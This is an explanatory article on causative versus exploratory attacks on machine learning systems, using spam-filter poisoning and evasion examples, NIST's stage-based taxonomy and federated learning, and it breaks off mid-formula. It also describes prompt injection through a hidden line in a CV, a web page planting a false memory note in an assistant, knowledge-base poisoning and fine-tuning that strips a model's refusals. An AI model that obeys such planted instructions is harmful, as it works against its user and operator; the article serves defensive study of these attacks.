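# Causative and Exploratory Attacks on Learning Systems

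## What does it mean to attack a system that learns?

Causative and exploratory attacks are two kinds of attack on machine learning systems, which derive their rules from examples. A causative attack influences what a system learns, while an exploratory attack probes or exploits what it has learned without affecting the learning. A research group at the University of California, Berkeley, introduced this distinction in 2006. Most later classifications are based instead on whether an attack takes place while developers are training a model or after they have put it to use. The two schemes classify many attacks the same way but differ on systems that keep changing after release.

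The word "attack" has a narrow sense in this field. *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006) uses it for attempts against the learning system itself, and uses "intrusion" for attempts against the computers that such a system guards. Stealing the password to a mail server is an intrusion, while wording an email so that the server's spam filter lets it through is an attack on a learner. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, makes a similar distinction and leaves attacks on the underlying platform to ordinary computer security.

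### An email filter

The learner is the part of a system that turns data into a rule for handling new inputs. In an email filter, the training data are old messages, each labeled "spam" for junk or "ham" for legitimate mail. The learner uses them to produce a rule called the hypothesis, written as f in the literature. When a new message x arrives, the filter computes its prediction, f(x).

Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, worked with SpamBayes, a filter with over 700,000 downloads at the time, and its arithmetic is simple enough to follow by hand. For each word, the learner finds the share s of spam messages that contain it and the share h of ham messages that contain it. The word's score is then

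score = s / (s + h).

In an invented example, "watch" occurs in 40 of 1,000 spam messages and 10 of 1,000 ham messages in the training data. Then s is 0.04, h is 0.01, and "watch" scores 0.8, which leans towards spam. SpamBayes pulls the scores of rare words towards a preset value because a few occurrences are weak evidence. To classify a new message, it combines the scores of the message's most telling words into a single number between 0 and 1. By default, it labels messages scoring up to 0.15 as ham, those above 0.9 as spam, and those in between as "unsure".

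So the hypothesis in SpamBayes is a table of word scores plus a rule for combining them. A neural network's hypothesis depends instead on its weights, the numbers that determine how strongly each part of the network acts on the next. Training adjusts these weights.

To choose one rule over another, a learner needs some measure of error, and a loss function supplies it. Squared error is a common one. If 1 stands for spam and 0 for ham, and the filter gives a message 0.8, the loss is (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 when the message really is spam and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 when it is ham. The learner then picks, out of the set F of rules that it can express, the one with the smallest total loss over the training data:

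f* = the f in F that minimises Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ),

where xᵢ is a training message, yᵢ its label and ℓ the loss. SpamBayes takes a shortcut and counts words where other learners search for a minimum. The dependence on data is the same either way: different examples give a different rule.

A mail filter's low loss on last month's mail is useful only if next month's mail resembles it. Many learning methods assume that it will, an assumption called stationarity. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010) pointed out in *The security of machine learning* that an attacker can break this assumption with some control over either the messages the filter trains on or the messages it later classifies.

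### Frozen, retrained, or always learning

In the simplest arrangement, a developer trains the filter, freezes it and then ships it. After that, no email can change the function f.

A filter that is never retrained becomes less accurate as spam and ordinary mail change. Nelson and colleagues therefore assumed an organisation that retrains SpamBayes periodically, for instance weekly, on all the mail its users receive. Between retrainings, f does not change. An email is at first only an input for f to classify, but at the next retraining it becomes part of the training data and slightly changes f.

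A system can also update after every input. Barreno and colleagues, in their 2006 paper, called such a continuously trained system an online learner. An online version of the email filter would add each message to its word counts as soon as the message had a label, so it would classify hardly any two messages with exactly the same f. This lets the filter keep up with change. But Barreno and colleagues argued that a learner whose prediction function changes over time also gives an adversary the opportunity to shape the change, and that a gradual attack of this kind may be hard to detect.

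The labels often come from users. According to Google's help page *Report spam in Gmail*, Gmail gets more efficient at identifying similar messages as a user reports more spam, and Google receives a copy of each reported email. Spammers can also open Gmail accounts and report messages.

### An assistant that keeps notes

Some systems change their behaviour although their weights stay fixed. One example is an assistant that runs on a large language model, a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. The model's training is finished, but the assistant can save notes. On Monday a user mentions that she is vegetarian, and the assistant saves this in a note. On Friday she asks for dinner ideas in a new conversation, and the software around the model gives it the note along with her question. If x is the question and m is the notes, the answer is now f(x, m) instead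 of f(x). The function f is the same on both days, but m has changed, so Friday's suggestions contain no meat.

Stored state here means anything a system keeps from one input and uses on later ones, such as word counts, weights, running statistics and saved notes. Saved notes are a form of persistent memory, which is text or records that an assistant saves and uses in later sessions without any change to its weights. In a related method, retrieval-augmented generation, the system looks up relevant documents in a separate collection and gives them to the model with the question. Vassilev and colleagues note that the operator can change such a system's knowledge without retraining.

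ChatGPT has had roughly this sort of memory for some time. OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* gives a harmless example in which a user once said that she likes Thai food, and ChatGPT may take that into account when she asks what to have for lunch. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, saved memories are stored separately from the chat history, so deleting a conversation does not delete the memories that came from it. Users can correct or remove these memories. On personal accounts, OpenAI may also use chats and remembered information to improve its models, if a separate setting allows it. A single remark can therefore become both a memory that the user can delete with a click and training data for a later model, which she cannot delete that way.

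### Poisoning, evasion and prompt injection

Three terms recur throughout the literature on attacks.

Poisoning means corrupting the data or other material that a system learns from or later relies on. For example, a prankster could poison an office spam filter by sending colleagues dozens of chatty, innocent emails that all mention a watch, so that the filter trained next week counts the word as evidence of legitimate mail.

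Evasion means crafting an input that a fixed model gets wrong. For example, a watch seller whose advertisements keep landing in the spam folder writes "timepiece" instead of "watch", and the filter lets the message through.

Prompt injection means placing instructions in text that a language model reads, so that the model follows them against its operator's or user's wishes. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in his CV telling the recruiter's model to approve him for interview.

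Say the prankster sends 70 such emails and they all enter the training data as ham. The word "watch" now occurs in 80 of 1,070 ham messages, so h rises from 0.01 to about 0.075 and the word's score drops from 0.8 to about 0.35, without any change to the filter's code. Barreno and colleagues described a neater version in 2010, for a filter that looks only at which words occur, not their order. A spammer who plans to send "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" first sends "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?", which is sensible advice made of the same words. If the filter trains on the advice as ham, the sales pitch is more likely to get through.

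Poisoning can also make a filter unusable. Nelson and colleagues sent SpamBayes emails containing an entire English dictionary of 98,568 words and had the filter train on them as spam. Ordinary words then acquired high spam scores, and the filter began to remove legitimate mail. In a training set of 10,000 messages, 101 attack emails (about 1%) were enough to make the filter useless to most people. The percentage makes the attack look a little more efficient than it was, because the emails were so long that 204 of them contained about seven times as many words as all the original mail combined.

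Bursztein (2018), in *Attacks against machine learning*, describes an attempt at evasion in Gmail. A spammer noticed that when the same attachment appeared several times in one message, Gmail displayed only the last copy. He put a long list of reputable web domains into an earlier copy, which readers never saw, to try to make the message look respectable to the classifier. He changed only his message, and the classifier was the same one that handled everyone else's mail.

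A spam filter does not follow instructions, so it has no close counterpart to prompt injection. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, traces the problem to the way language models process text. A database can keep a command strictly separate from the data it operates on. A language model receives the recruiter's request and the applicant's CV as one run of text, with no built-in boundary between them, and predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word). He doubts that anyone will ever solve the problem completely. In his example, the hidden line is gone once the model has finished with that CV, and the model handles the next applicant as before. This would not hold if the recruiter's assistant kept notes.

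### What a classification is for

Sorting attacks into classes is ordinary security practice. In their 2010 paper, Barreno and colleagues describe identifying the classes of attack a system faces, assessing how well it withstands each one, and then strengthening it against them. Machine learning researchers and security engineers also need a shared vocabulary because they often use different words for the same thing, which Vassilev and colleagues give as one reason for their report. But the main purpose of a label should be to help a defender identify what the attacker controls, what needs protecting and, if the attack has already succeeded, what needs repair.

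The watch seller and the prankster show how much this difference can matter. The seller controls only his own advertisements. Knowing how the filter reacts helps him, so the operator should reveal little about it. Bursztein recommends giving senders minimal, delayed feedback and limiting how many messages anyone can test. The "timepiece" email exploits a weakness that a later version of the filter may fix, but it leaves f unchanged, so the operator has no damage inside the filter to undo after spotting it.

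Those measures do little against the prankster, because he controls part of the training data and doesn't need to test anything. To counter poisoning, Bursztein recommends limiting how much any one user can contribute to training, comparing each new classifier with its predecessor, and requiring the new classifier to get a fixed set of test examples right before launch. Cleanup also differs, because the damage is in the word scores. The operator has to find the 70 emails in the training data, remove them and retrain. Deleting them from people's inboxes would leave the scores unchanged.

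But the prankster and the watch seller both did all their work by sending email to the filter while it was in service, so an observer could not have told from the timing which of them was poisoning it. The note-keeping assistant is even harder to classify. Suppose a hidden line on a web page gets it to save a false note about its user. Nobody has retrained the model and its weights are unchanged, but the note will still be available in next month's conversations. Whether the system has "learned" anything depends on what one takes learning to be. Should a defender name an attack by when it happens, or by whether it changes what the system has learned?

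## What did the causative–exploratory distinction originally say?

Barreno and colleagues set out their scheme in 2006, using the example of a network intrusion detector, a program that sorts network traffic into normal activity and break-ins. They revised it in 2010 and illustrated it with spam. Huang, Joseph and colleagues (2011) extended it in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, published long before the NIST report of the same title.

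Influence, which separates causative from exploratory attacks, was one of three axes. The other two describe the damage. "Security violation" is the kind of mistake the attacker wants. An integrity attack gets spam into the inbox, which the papers call a false negative because "positive" means malicious. An availability attack makes the filter discard legitimate mail or, in the 2006 wording, make so many errors of either kind that it becomes unusable. "Specificity" is a spectrum from targeted attacks, which concern one message or a few, to indiscriminate attacks on a broad class of messages.

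The security violation is not always a good guide to the attacker's motive. If a spammer makes a filter discard so much good mail that the user turns it off, he has carried out an availability attack, even though his goal was to get his advertisements read.

### Eight classes of attack

Two options on each of three axes give eight classes. Barreno and colleagues illustrated them in 2010 with these attacks on a spam filter:

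| | Integrity | Availability |
|---|---|---|
| **Causative, targeted** | Mis-train the filter to pass one particular spam | Mis-train the filter to block one particular message |
| **Causative, indiscriminate** | Mis-train the filter to pass any one of several spams | Mis-train the filter to block normal mail in general |
| **Exploratory, targeted** | Disguise one chosen spam | Flood one chosen inbox with replies |
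| **Exploratory, indiscriminate** | Disguise whichever spam will get through | Flood any of several inboxes with replies |

In their causative integrity attack, a spammer first sends harmless advice made of the same words as a sales pitch for a watch, then sends the pitch. This works only if the filter retrains on the advice before the sales campaign starts, and a word that is already a strong sign of spam, such as "Viagra", is harder to make look harmless. The attack is targeted if the spammer has one fixed pitch, and indiscriminate if he has many variants and needs only one to pass.

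The dictionary emails that poisoned SpamBayes are an example of a causative availability attack. The exploratory integrity attack is evasion, in which a spammer alters the headers or swaps familiar spam words for rarer synonyms. The spammer can disguise the message only so much, because readers still have to understand the advertisement.

In an exploratory availability attack, the attacker sends out spam with the victim's address forged as the sender, and the victim's inbox fills with bounce messages, automatic holiday replies and angry demands to stop. Finding the real mail among them takes too long. This is an odd category because the replies aren't spam, so the filter has made no obvious mistake, and the attack would work just as well on a mailbox with no learning filter. Barreno and colleagues acknowledged that exploratory availability attacks on the learning part of a system are uncommon,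 and suspected that an attacker with no control over training has easier ways to deny service.

### What makes an attack exploratory?

The definition of an exploratory attack continued to require that the attack not affect training, but the description of what the attack does changed. In 2006 Barreno and colleagues wrote that such attacks do not alter training but use techniques such as probing the learner to "discover information". In 2010 they wrote that exploratory attacks "exploit misclassifications but do not affect training". Huang and colleagues again described the attacks as discovering information, and added that the information might concern the training data.

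The change matters for some ordinary cases. A spammer who writes "timepiece" on a hunch, and never checks whether his email arrived, has exploited a misclassification without discovering anything. A rival who spends a week testing the filter and recording the results has discovered a great deal but may have exploited nothing. The flood of replies to a forged address fits neither description. All three count as exploratory because they leave training alone, which is the condition every version shares. The category therefore includes every attack that isn't causative, so "exploratory" is a slightly misleading name.

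The definition of a causative attack changed less. In each version the attacker influences learning through the training data. But the 2010 and 2011 papers also describe the axis in terms of capability, meaning whether the attacker is *able* to influence that data. An attacker can have this ability without using it. For example, someone whose emails regularly enter a filter's training set has the ability even when he only wants to get one advertisement past the filter.

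Huang and colleagues also added privacy to the security violations, which makes twelve classes if it can combine with every category on the other axes. In a privacy attack, the attacker uses the learner to obtain confidential information. Barreno and colleagues, from the same group, had already noted in 2010 that a filter's handling of certain keywords might reveal what its users' mail usually contains.

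If a company publishes the average salary of a ten-person team, anyone who knows nine of the salaries can calculate the tenth. Huang and colleagues describe a similar attack on systems that add random noise to their answers. The attacker knows every record but one. He simulates the system's answers for each possible value of the missing record, queries the real system repeatedly, and picks the value whose simulated answers best match the real ones. The attack fails if the system adds enough noise. This attack is exploratory because the attacker only queries the system. It would be causative if he could also plant records in the training data to make the system reveal more about the others.

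### The two games

The 2010 paper also states the distinction mathematically, as two games between an attacker and a defender. A probability distribution here is a source of messages, with some kinds more likely than others. In the exploratory game:

1. The defender chooses a learning procedure H.
2. The attacker chooses a procedure A_E for shaping the messages on which the filter will have to perform.
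3. A source P_T, which the attacker does not control, supplies the training set X.
4. The learner produces the hypothesis f = H(X).
5. The attacker's procedure produces a new source, P_E = A_E(X, f), and this supplies the evaluation set E.
6. The players add up the cost of the filter's decisions on E:

total cost = Σ C(x, f(x), y), over all (x, y) in E.

Here x is a message, y its true label, and C the cost to the defender of giving it the label f(x). Barreno and colleagues usually treat the defender's cost as the attacker's gain. The other two axes affect the game through C. In an integrity attack, C is high for spam that gets through, and in an availability attack, it is high for lost legitimate mail. A targeted attack concentrates the high costs on a few messages.

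Suppose each spam message that reaches an inbox has a cost of 1 and every other outcome has a cost of 0. A spammer sends 1,000 advertisements for watches, and f catches them all, so the total cost is 0. He then replaces "watch" with "timepiece", which changes E but not f. Now 400 of the advertisements get through, and the total cost is 400.

The attacker in A_E(X, f) knows a lot, since his procedure can use both the training data X and the finished filter f. Barreno and colleagues treat this as the extreme case. An attacker may know only part of X, or only what kind of rule f is, and may have to learn the rest by sending test messages and watching what happens to them. They call this probing. They still generally assume that he knows the learning algorithm, on the usual security principle that it is safer to overestimate an attacker.

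In the causative game, the attacker picks both A_E and a second procedure, A_T, at step 2. A_T determines the training source P_T. The remaining steps are the same, but X now contains whatever he put there, and f = H(X) depends on it. The watch seller can now change f by sending his harmless advice first and waiting for the filter to train on it. He then sends the original 1,000 advertisements unchanged. If 900 get through, the cost is 900.

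The attacker in the causative game chooses both A_T and A_E, so he can poison the filter and also write "timepiece". He can also choose an A_T that leaves the training mail unchanged, which puts him back in the exploratory game. If poisoning carries no penalty, his best result is therefore never worse than it would be in the exploratory game. Huang and colleagues made this easier to see by merging the two games into one, in which an exploratory attack doesn't use A_T.

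Some attacks require both tampering with the training data and evading the trained detector. Barreno and colleagues discuss the "red herring" attack that Newsome, Karp and Song devised against Polygraph, a detector for malicious programs that keep changing their appearance. One of Polygraph's methods learns rules that require every feature in a set to be present. The attacker adds meaningless features to the malicious samples on which Polygraph trains, and the learner includes them in its rule. The attacker then releases a version without those features, which the detector lets through.

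Taken by itself, that release is evasion. Someone with no part in the poisoning could send the same program and benefit from the same faulty rule. The release belongs to a causative attack only because of what the attacker did earlier. The influence axis therefore separates whole games and the capabilities that go with them, and we can't always use it to classify a single email.

In theory, a causative attacker can also make every exploratory move, but Huang and colleagues point out that some can influence only the training data. They give the example of their own attacks on SpamBayes, in which the filter misclassifies legitimate messages written by people other than the attacker.

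### The attacks on SpamBayes

Nelson and colleagues chose SpamBayes partly because it relied purely on machine learning and researchers already knew it well. Most earlier attacks on spam filters had been exploratory, but theirs were causative because the attacker could send emails that the filter would later train on. The attacker could write anything in the body of an email but had little control over its headers, and the filter always trained on these emails as spam.

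That last restriction makes the attack fairly realistic, since nobody has to mislabel anything. An organisation that trains on all its mail will include the attack emails automatically. If staff label the training data by hand, they will correctly mark these emails as spam. Even a filter that trains only on its mistakes might train on them, if the attacker can write emails that it currently misclassifies.

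The dictionary attack is indiscriminate, and its emails contain as many words as possible. This is the right strategy against SpamBayes because adding one word to an attack email does not affect another word's score, and raising a word's score never lowers the overall spam score of a message that contains it. For an attacker who knows nothing about the victim's future mail, the only downside of adding another word is therefore a longer email.

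Most of the damage from a dictionary attack comes from rare words. Suppose a filter trains on 5,000 spam and 5,000 ham messages, without the adjustment that SpamBayes makes for rare words. "Thursday" occurs in 250 spam and 1,000 ham messages, so it scores 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.2) = 0.2. "Plumber" occurs in 2 spam and 10 ham messages and scores about 0.17. The filter then trains on 101 dictionary emails as spam, each containing both words. "Thursday" rises to about 0.26, which is still good evidence of legitimate mail, but "plumber" rises to about 0.91. Any one rare word is unlikely to appear in a future message, but Huang and colleagues explain that a typical message is quite likely to contain several.

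The experiments used the TREC 2005 spam corpus, a public collection of 92,189 emails (52,790 spam and 39,399 ham) based on mail from the energy company Enron. Barreno and colleagues reported results in 2010 for training inboxes of about 1,000 messages, half of them spam, with attack emails making up 1%. That is only about ten emails. The table gives the fate of legitimate mail:

| Attack | Labeled ham | Labeled unsure | Labeled spam |
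|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 2.5% | 0.0% |
| English dictionary | 66% | 23% | 12% |
| Common words from Usenet | 47% | 29% | 24% |
| Every possible word | 4.6% | 12% | 83% |

The "optimal" attack in the last row caused a drop from 97% to 4.6%, but nobody could send an email containing every possible word and misspelling. The middle rows are a better guide to what an attacker could do. The Usenet list, taken from postings to an old network of discussion groups, did more harm than the dictionary because it included slang and common spelling mistakes. All three attacks raised the share of spam the filter caught from 80% to at least 98%, because the filter now treated nearly every email as suspect.

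Inbox size affects the figures. In a 2008 paper, Nelson and colleagues used inboxes of 10,000 messages and reported that the Usenet attack at 1% made the filter misclassify 36% of ham, which is less than you would expect from the results for smaller inboxes.

Is this worse than one should expect from any learner with bad data? Kearns and Li had proved in 1993, in a general mathematical model of learning, that an attacker with arbitrary control over a fraction β of the examples can prevent a learner from guaranteeing an error rate of ε whenever

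β ≥ ε / (1 + ε).

At β = 1%, the theorem rules out a guarantee of error below about 1%. Under the optimal attack, SpamBayes failed to recognise about 95% of ham. The comparison is loose, because the theorem limits what learners can guarantee and does not show that a practical spam filter could get near that limit. Still, most of the damage seems to come from how SpamBayes learns rather than from any general limit on learning from contaminated data.

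The focused attack is the targeted counterpart. Nelson and colleagues imagine a contractor who wants to stop a customer from receiving a competitor's bid. He sends the customer spam containing the names of the competitor, its products and its employees. After the filter trains on this spam, the genuine bid looks like spam to it, while the customer's other mail arrives mostly as usual.

The attacker's success depends on how much of the bid he can guess. In the 2010 experiments, again with 1% contamination, Barreno and colleagues found that 78% of target emails were still classified as ham when the attacker had guessed a tenth of their words. That fell to 30% with 30% of the words guessed, about 6% with half guessed, and none with 90% guessed. These percentages come from only 35 attacks, but the trend is clear enough. Focused attack emails were also harder to screen out with the group's RONI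 method, which tests each message's effect before the filter trains on it. It rejected every dictionary email but no more than a quarter of the focused ones.

These results come from one filter of the 2000s, tested on mail that was already a few years old, so they don't show how a large commercial filter would perform today. Even at the time, Nelson and colleagues noted that SpamAssassin, another popular filter, used a similar learner as only one of several components.

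### Does it matter when the attack happens?

Barreno and colleagues call the watch seller's attack causative, even though the harmless advice reaches a filter that is already sorting people's mail. Their general description of a classifier allows for this, because training steps may alternate with evaluation and the learner may retrain on old and new data together. A diagram in Barreno's doctoral thesis, *Evaluating the Security of Machine Learning Algorithms* (2008), shows retraining merging the evaluation set E into the training set X. The 2006 paper applies the causative label to an attack spread over repeated retraining, and Huang and colleagues do the same with the "Boiling Frog" attack, which adds poison gradually over several weeks.

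The distinction depends on training, not on whether a product has been released. The original descriptions sometimes imply that training is over before an exploratory attack begins. Barreno, for example, says in his introduction that exploratory attacks "take place post-training". This is true of a filter that is never retrained. But if a filter retrains every Friday, an email that arrives on Wednesday comes after one round of training and before the next, so the phrase can't serve as a definition.

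The games have the same difficulty. Each is a one-shot game in which the learner trains first and then faces the evaluation data. Barreno and colleagues mention an iterated version, in which the players repeat the game and remember earlier rounds, but its rules include no step that moves E into the next round's X. Huang and colleagues add in a footnote that their game describes batch training, where a learner trains on a fixed collection of data. They explain that the attacker then need not adapt his poisoning as he goes along, unless the data change over time and make periodic retraining desirable.

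Barreno and colleagues defined a different game for a learner that updates after every input. The defender has several classifiers, called experts, and combines their predictions. In each round, the defender updates how the experts are combined according to their past performance, and the attacker chooses a source of data. The system receives one example from that source, makes its prediction, and incurs a loss. The game has no A_T or A_E, and a single distribution, P, replaces both P_T and P_E, because the example that tests the system in one round also helps to determine how it combines the experts in the next. Barreno and colleagues present this game among the defences against causative attacks. That seems right, but the formal contrast between the two kinds of attacker disappears once a system learns from every example it classifies.

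Every version of the distinction refers to training data. The narrow reading takes this literally, so an attack is causative only if it changes the learned hypothesis through the training data. Later researchers used the terms in much the same way. *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (2012) describes causative attacks as manipulating training data and exploratory attacks as exploiting the classifier. It treats poisoning as a causative attack that injects specially made points into the training set.

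The 2010 paper also describes an exploratory attacker more loosely, as one who "does not influence the learned classifier", without specifying the means of influence. Two of the paper's own examples count against taking this to mean that any lasting change to the classifier's behaviour is causative, although the phrase alone could support that reading.

The first is an attack that Chung and Mok devised against Autograph, a system that learns rules for blocking computer worms. The attacker behaves like an infected machine until Autograph starts to study his traffic, then sends data resembling legitimate requests. Autograph infers a rule from the data and blocks the real requests too. Barreno and colleagues classify this as causative. In the second, an intrusion prevention system has finished training and blocks any machine that sends an intrusion. The attacker sends intrusions that appear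 to come from an innocent machine, and the system blocks that machine. Barreno and colleagues classify this as exploratory.

In both cases the attacker's traffic makes the system turn away legitimate traffic later. The intrusion prevention system must also store something, if only the innocent machine's address, to keep blocking it. But it learns no new rule for recognising intrusions; it correctly recognises the forged ones and applies an existing policy. On the narrow reading, an attack can therefore be exploratory even if it changes what a system stores and how it treats other people from then on.

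## How does it differ from sorting attacks by training and deployment?

In the NIST report, Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks along five dimensions: the type of AI system, the stage of its life cycle when the attack occurs, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The goals resemble the Berkeley group's "security violation". The report has no influence axis, but the stage of the attack captures most of the same distinction.

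Vassilev and colleagues sort attacks on predictive AI, which includes classifiers such as spam filters, into a training stage and a deployment stage. In the training stage, an attacker may control some of the training data, their labels, the model's parameters or the code of the learning algorithm. All the resulting attacks count as poisoning. In the deployment stage, the model is already trained, and the attacker can mount evasion or privacy attacks. The sorting depends on when the attacker acts, because even an availability attack that begins in training usually does its harm in deployment.

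The two schemes match on the simplest cases. The dictionary emails that ruined SpamBayes are causative and belong to training, while the "timepiece" email is exploratory and belongs to deployment. Vassilev and colleagues also give a better example of an exploratory availability attack than the flood of replies to a forged address. In an energy-latency attack, someone with only ordinary access to a neural network sends inputs that take it unusually long to process.

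The term "training" is ambiguous, however. Vassilev and colleagues describe detectors that watch for attacks on industrial control systems. Operators often retrain these detectors on data from the running plant, because normal readings drift over time. An attacker can imitate the signals of corrupted sensors while the operators are collecting data, so that the detector later ignores a real attack. Vassilev and colleagues describe this as happening "at training time", although the plant is running and the detector may have been in use for years. "Training" here means that the system will learn from the data. Someone who took it to mean the period before release would classify the same attack under deployment.

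### Stages of a generative model

Generative AI has a longer training stage. Developers usually start by pre-training a model on a huge collection of data, much of it from the internet, to teach it general patterns. They then fine-tune it on smaller, more carefully chosen datasets, such as example answers written by people or human judgments of which answer is better. An attacker can poison any of these sources.

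Vassilev and colleagues trace many deployment-stage attacks to four common practices. Developers put their instructions in the same prompt as untrusted text, systems fetch outside material while running, and other software acts on a model's output without anyone checking it. The fourth is using agents, programs that repeatedly prompt a model, carry out the actions it selects and put the results into its next prompt.

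Attacks on retrieval are harder to sort this way. In what Vassilev and colleagues call knowledge base poisoning, the attacker adds a document to the collection that a retrieval system searches, so that the model gives the attacker's chosen answer to certain questions. One document can be enough. They class this as a deployment attack, under indirect prompt injection, in which a third party plants instructions in material that the model will read. The name suggests data poisoning, but they define that as control over part of the *training* data. *Defending Retrieval-Augmented Intrusion Detection Against Knowledge Poisoning and Prompt Injection* (2026) blurs this definition by attributing to NIST a version that covers "training or inference data".

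On the narrow reading, knowledge base poisoning is exploratory, because the poisoned document doesn't change the model's weights. But the document stays in the collection and can affect everyone who later asks a matching question. On a wider reading, an attack is causative if it changes any stored state that the system may use when handling later inputs, which would include knowledge base poisoning. Vassilev and colleagues mention an agent's memory only in passing and have no separate class for attacks on it.

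Fine-tuning can also happen after release. Some companies let customers train a finished model further on their own data, and a customer can use this service to remove the model's refusals. This attack is causative even on the narrow reading, since it changes the weights through training data, but the model may have been on sale for months.

NIST published the first edition of this taxonomy in January 2024. According to SC Media's *NIST releases new AI attack taxonomy with expanded GenAI section*, the 2025 edition describes the stages of generative AI in more detail and adds the section on agents. The 2025 edition seems to be the latest, since NIST's web page for the report by Vassilev and colleagues mentions corrections but no later edition.

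### How influence turned into timing

The two vocabularies were compatible at first. Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, who called poisoning causative in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, attacked the support vector machine, a classifier that separates two classes with as wide a margin as it can. They looked for a single training point that would do as much damage as possible:

choose x_c to maximise Σ max(0, 1 − yₖ f_c(xₖ)).

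Here f_c is the rule that the machine learns from its training data plus the attack point x_c. The sum runs over a separate set of examples xₖ with labels yₖ, which are +1 or −1. Each term is zero if the rule classifies the example correctly by a large enough margin, and grows as the rule's error gets worse. The attacker takes an ordinary point, gives it the wrong label, and moves it by small steps in the direction that increases the sum fastest, recomputing the rule after each step.

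The mathematical problem in evasion is different. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2018), in *SoK*, a survey of attacks and defences, give a standard version:

find the smallest r such that h(x + r) = l.

Here h is the trained model, x is an input it classifies correctly, r is the attacker's change to that input, and l is the wrong label the attacker wants. For images, r can be too small for a person to notice. One quick method shifts every pixel by the same small amount, up or down, whichever increases the model's error. Papernot and colleagues report that a handwritten-digit classifier, almost as accurate as the best of its time, misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits.

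In the poisoning problem, the rule f_c depends on the attacker's choice of x_c, while in the evasion problem h stays the same whatever r he picks. The influence axis captures this difference, and neither formula specifies when the attack happens. But researchers usually train a model once on a fixed dataset and then test it. In that setup, poisoning always happens before the test and evasion during it, so "causative" and "training-time" describe the same attacks. This is probably why people began to treat the terms as equivalent.

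Biggio, Nelson and Laskov considered an attacker who usually can't get into an existing training database but can supply new examples, for instance through the public repositories and decoy machines from which defenders collect malware. These sources keep filling up while earlier versions of the detector are in use, so the collection of training data overlaps with deployment.

Later work tied the terms more firmly to timing. According to *Defending Retrieval-Augmented Intrusion Detection Against Knowledge Poisoning and Prompt Injection*, Biggio and colleagues proposed a framework for testing classifiers, which distinguished evasion at test time from poisoning at training time. Biggio and Roli's survey "Wild Patterns" (2018) then traced such threats from simple classifiers to deep networks. In the same year, Papernot and colleagues equated exploratory attacks with attacks at inference time,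 when a trained model is in use. In their introduction, they use "exploratory" more narrowly, for attacks that make a model produce a chosen output, and call attempts to extract the model "oracle attacks". By contrast, the Berkeley group's 2006 description of exploratory attacks emphasized discovering information.

By 2019, timing was a common way to classify attacks. A draft taxonomy from NIST (2019) referred to security challenges in the training and testing phases. In the same year, Pitropakis and colleagues published a taxonomy that divided attacks into poisoning at training time and evasion at run time. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) calls Pitropakis and colleagues' taxonomy one of the earliest structured taxonomies, although the Berkeley scheme is 13 years older.

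### What the stage view gained

Papernot and colleagues had a good reason to change the framework. They wanted to examine the whole path that data take through a system, not just the learning algorithm. In a self-driving car, a camera photographs a road sign, software turns the photograph into numbers, the model estimates what the sign is, and the car brakes. An attacker can interfere at any of these points. For example, Kurakin and colleagues printed images designed to fool a model and photographed the prints, and the model still got them wrong. The Berkeley games start with a source of finished messages, so they cannot represent this kind of detail.

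The training category can also include attacks on learning that don't touch the training data. Someone can tamper with the training software, which Papernot and colleagues call logic corruption, or publish a ready-made model with altered weights, which Vassilev and colleagues count as model poisoning. Both change what the system does, but neither fits the original definition of a causative attack, which requires the attacker to work through the training data X. The first attacker tampers with the learning procedure H, and the second with the finished rule f.

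A weakness of the narrow reading is that it counts poisoning a model's data as an attack on the model's learning, but not rewriting the learning algorithm.

Some recent papers still use the influence axis, though not always in its original sense. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026) lists influence separately from the division into training and testing phases. *FRAME* (2025), a method for assessing risks to machine learning systems, keeps the words "causative" and "exploratory" but puts them under the heading "By Attack Phase". It also counts direct changes to the model as causative, which avoids the problem with logic corruption.

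*Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) divides attacks into "exploratory" ones, which only extract information, and "exploitative" ones, which cause disruption. Evasion is exploitative in this scheme, so the watch seller's "timepiece" email would no longer be exploratory. Some taxonomies leave out influence entirely. *Behavior-Aware and Generalizable Defense Against Black-Box Adversarial Attacks for ML-Based IDS* (2025), for example, sorts attacks by the attacker's knowledge and purpose and by the attack's timing and frequency. Readers who see "exploratory attack" in a recent paper should therefore check how the paper defines it.

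### Crossing the two axes

Whether an attack influences learning and when it takes place are separate questions, so we can combine them. The table uses the everyday sense of timing, before or after release:

| | Before release | In service |
|---|---|---|
| **Causative** | An attacker poisons a pre-training corpus | A spammer mis-trains a filter through its weekly retraining |
| **Exploratory** | A participant in federated learning infers other participants' data | A spammer evades a fixed filter |

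The poisoned corpus is a practical threat because developers train large models on more text than anyone could check. Some publishers of training data distribute a list of web addresses rather than the content itself. Vassilev and colleagues explain that an attacker may be able to buy some of the listed domains and replace their content, so that anyone who downloads the dataset afterwards trains on the attacker's material. They recommend that publishers also supply cryptographic hashes, which are short fingerprints of the original content that reveal any change. The two schemes do not differ in how they classify this attack, or in how they classify evasion of a fixed filter.

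The two ways of sorting can disagree about the mis-trained filter, because the watch seller's harmless advice is a causative attack on a deployed system. But if "training" means what it does in the industrial example, the top two cells merge, because the filter will train on the advice whenever it arrives. Papernot and colleagues similarly use their chapter on training to discuss attacks that slowly alter a continuously updated model, while acknowledging that the attacker can submit the inputs at run time.

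The remaining cell, exploratory attacks before release, is easy to overlook. Such attacks can occur in federated learning, where several participants train a shared model without pooling their data. Each participant uses its own records to compute an update to the model and sends only that update to a server. The server combines the updates, adjusts the model and starts another round.

These updates can reveal the records behind them. Suppose two clinics want to predict whether a patient will be back in hospital within a month, using the patient's age and number of earlier admissions:

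prediction = w₁ × age + w₂ × admissions + b.

As its update, each clinic sends the gradient of the squared error, which measures how fast the error would grow if w₁, w₂ or b increased. If e is the prediction minus the actual outcome for one patient, the gradient is

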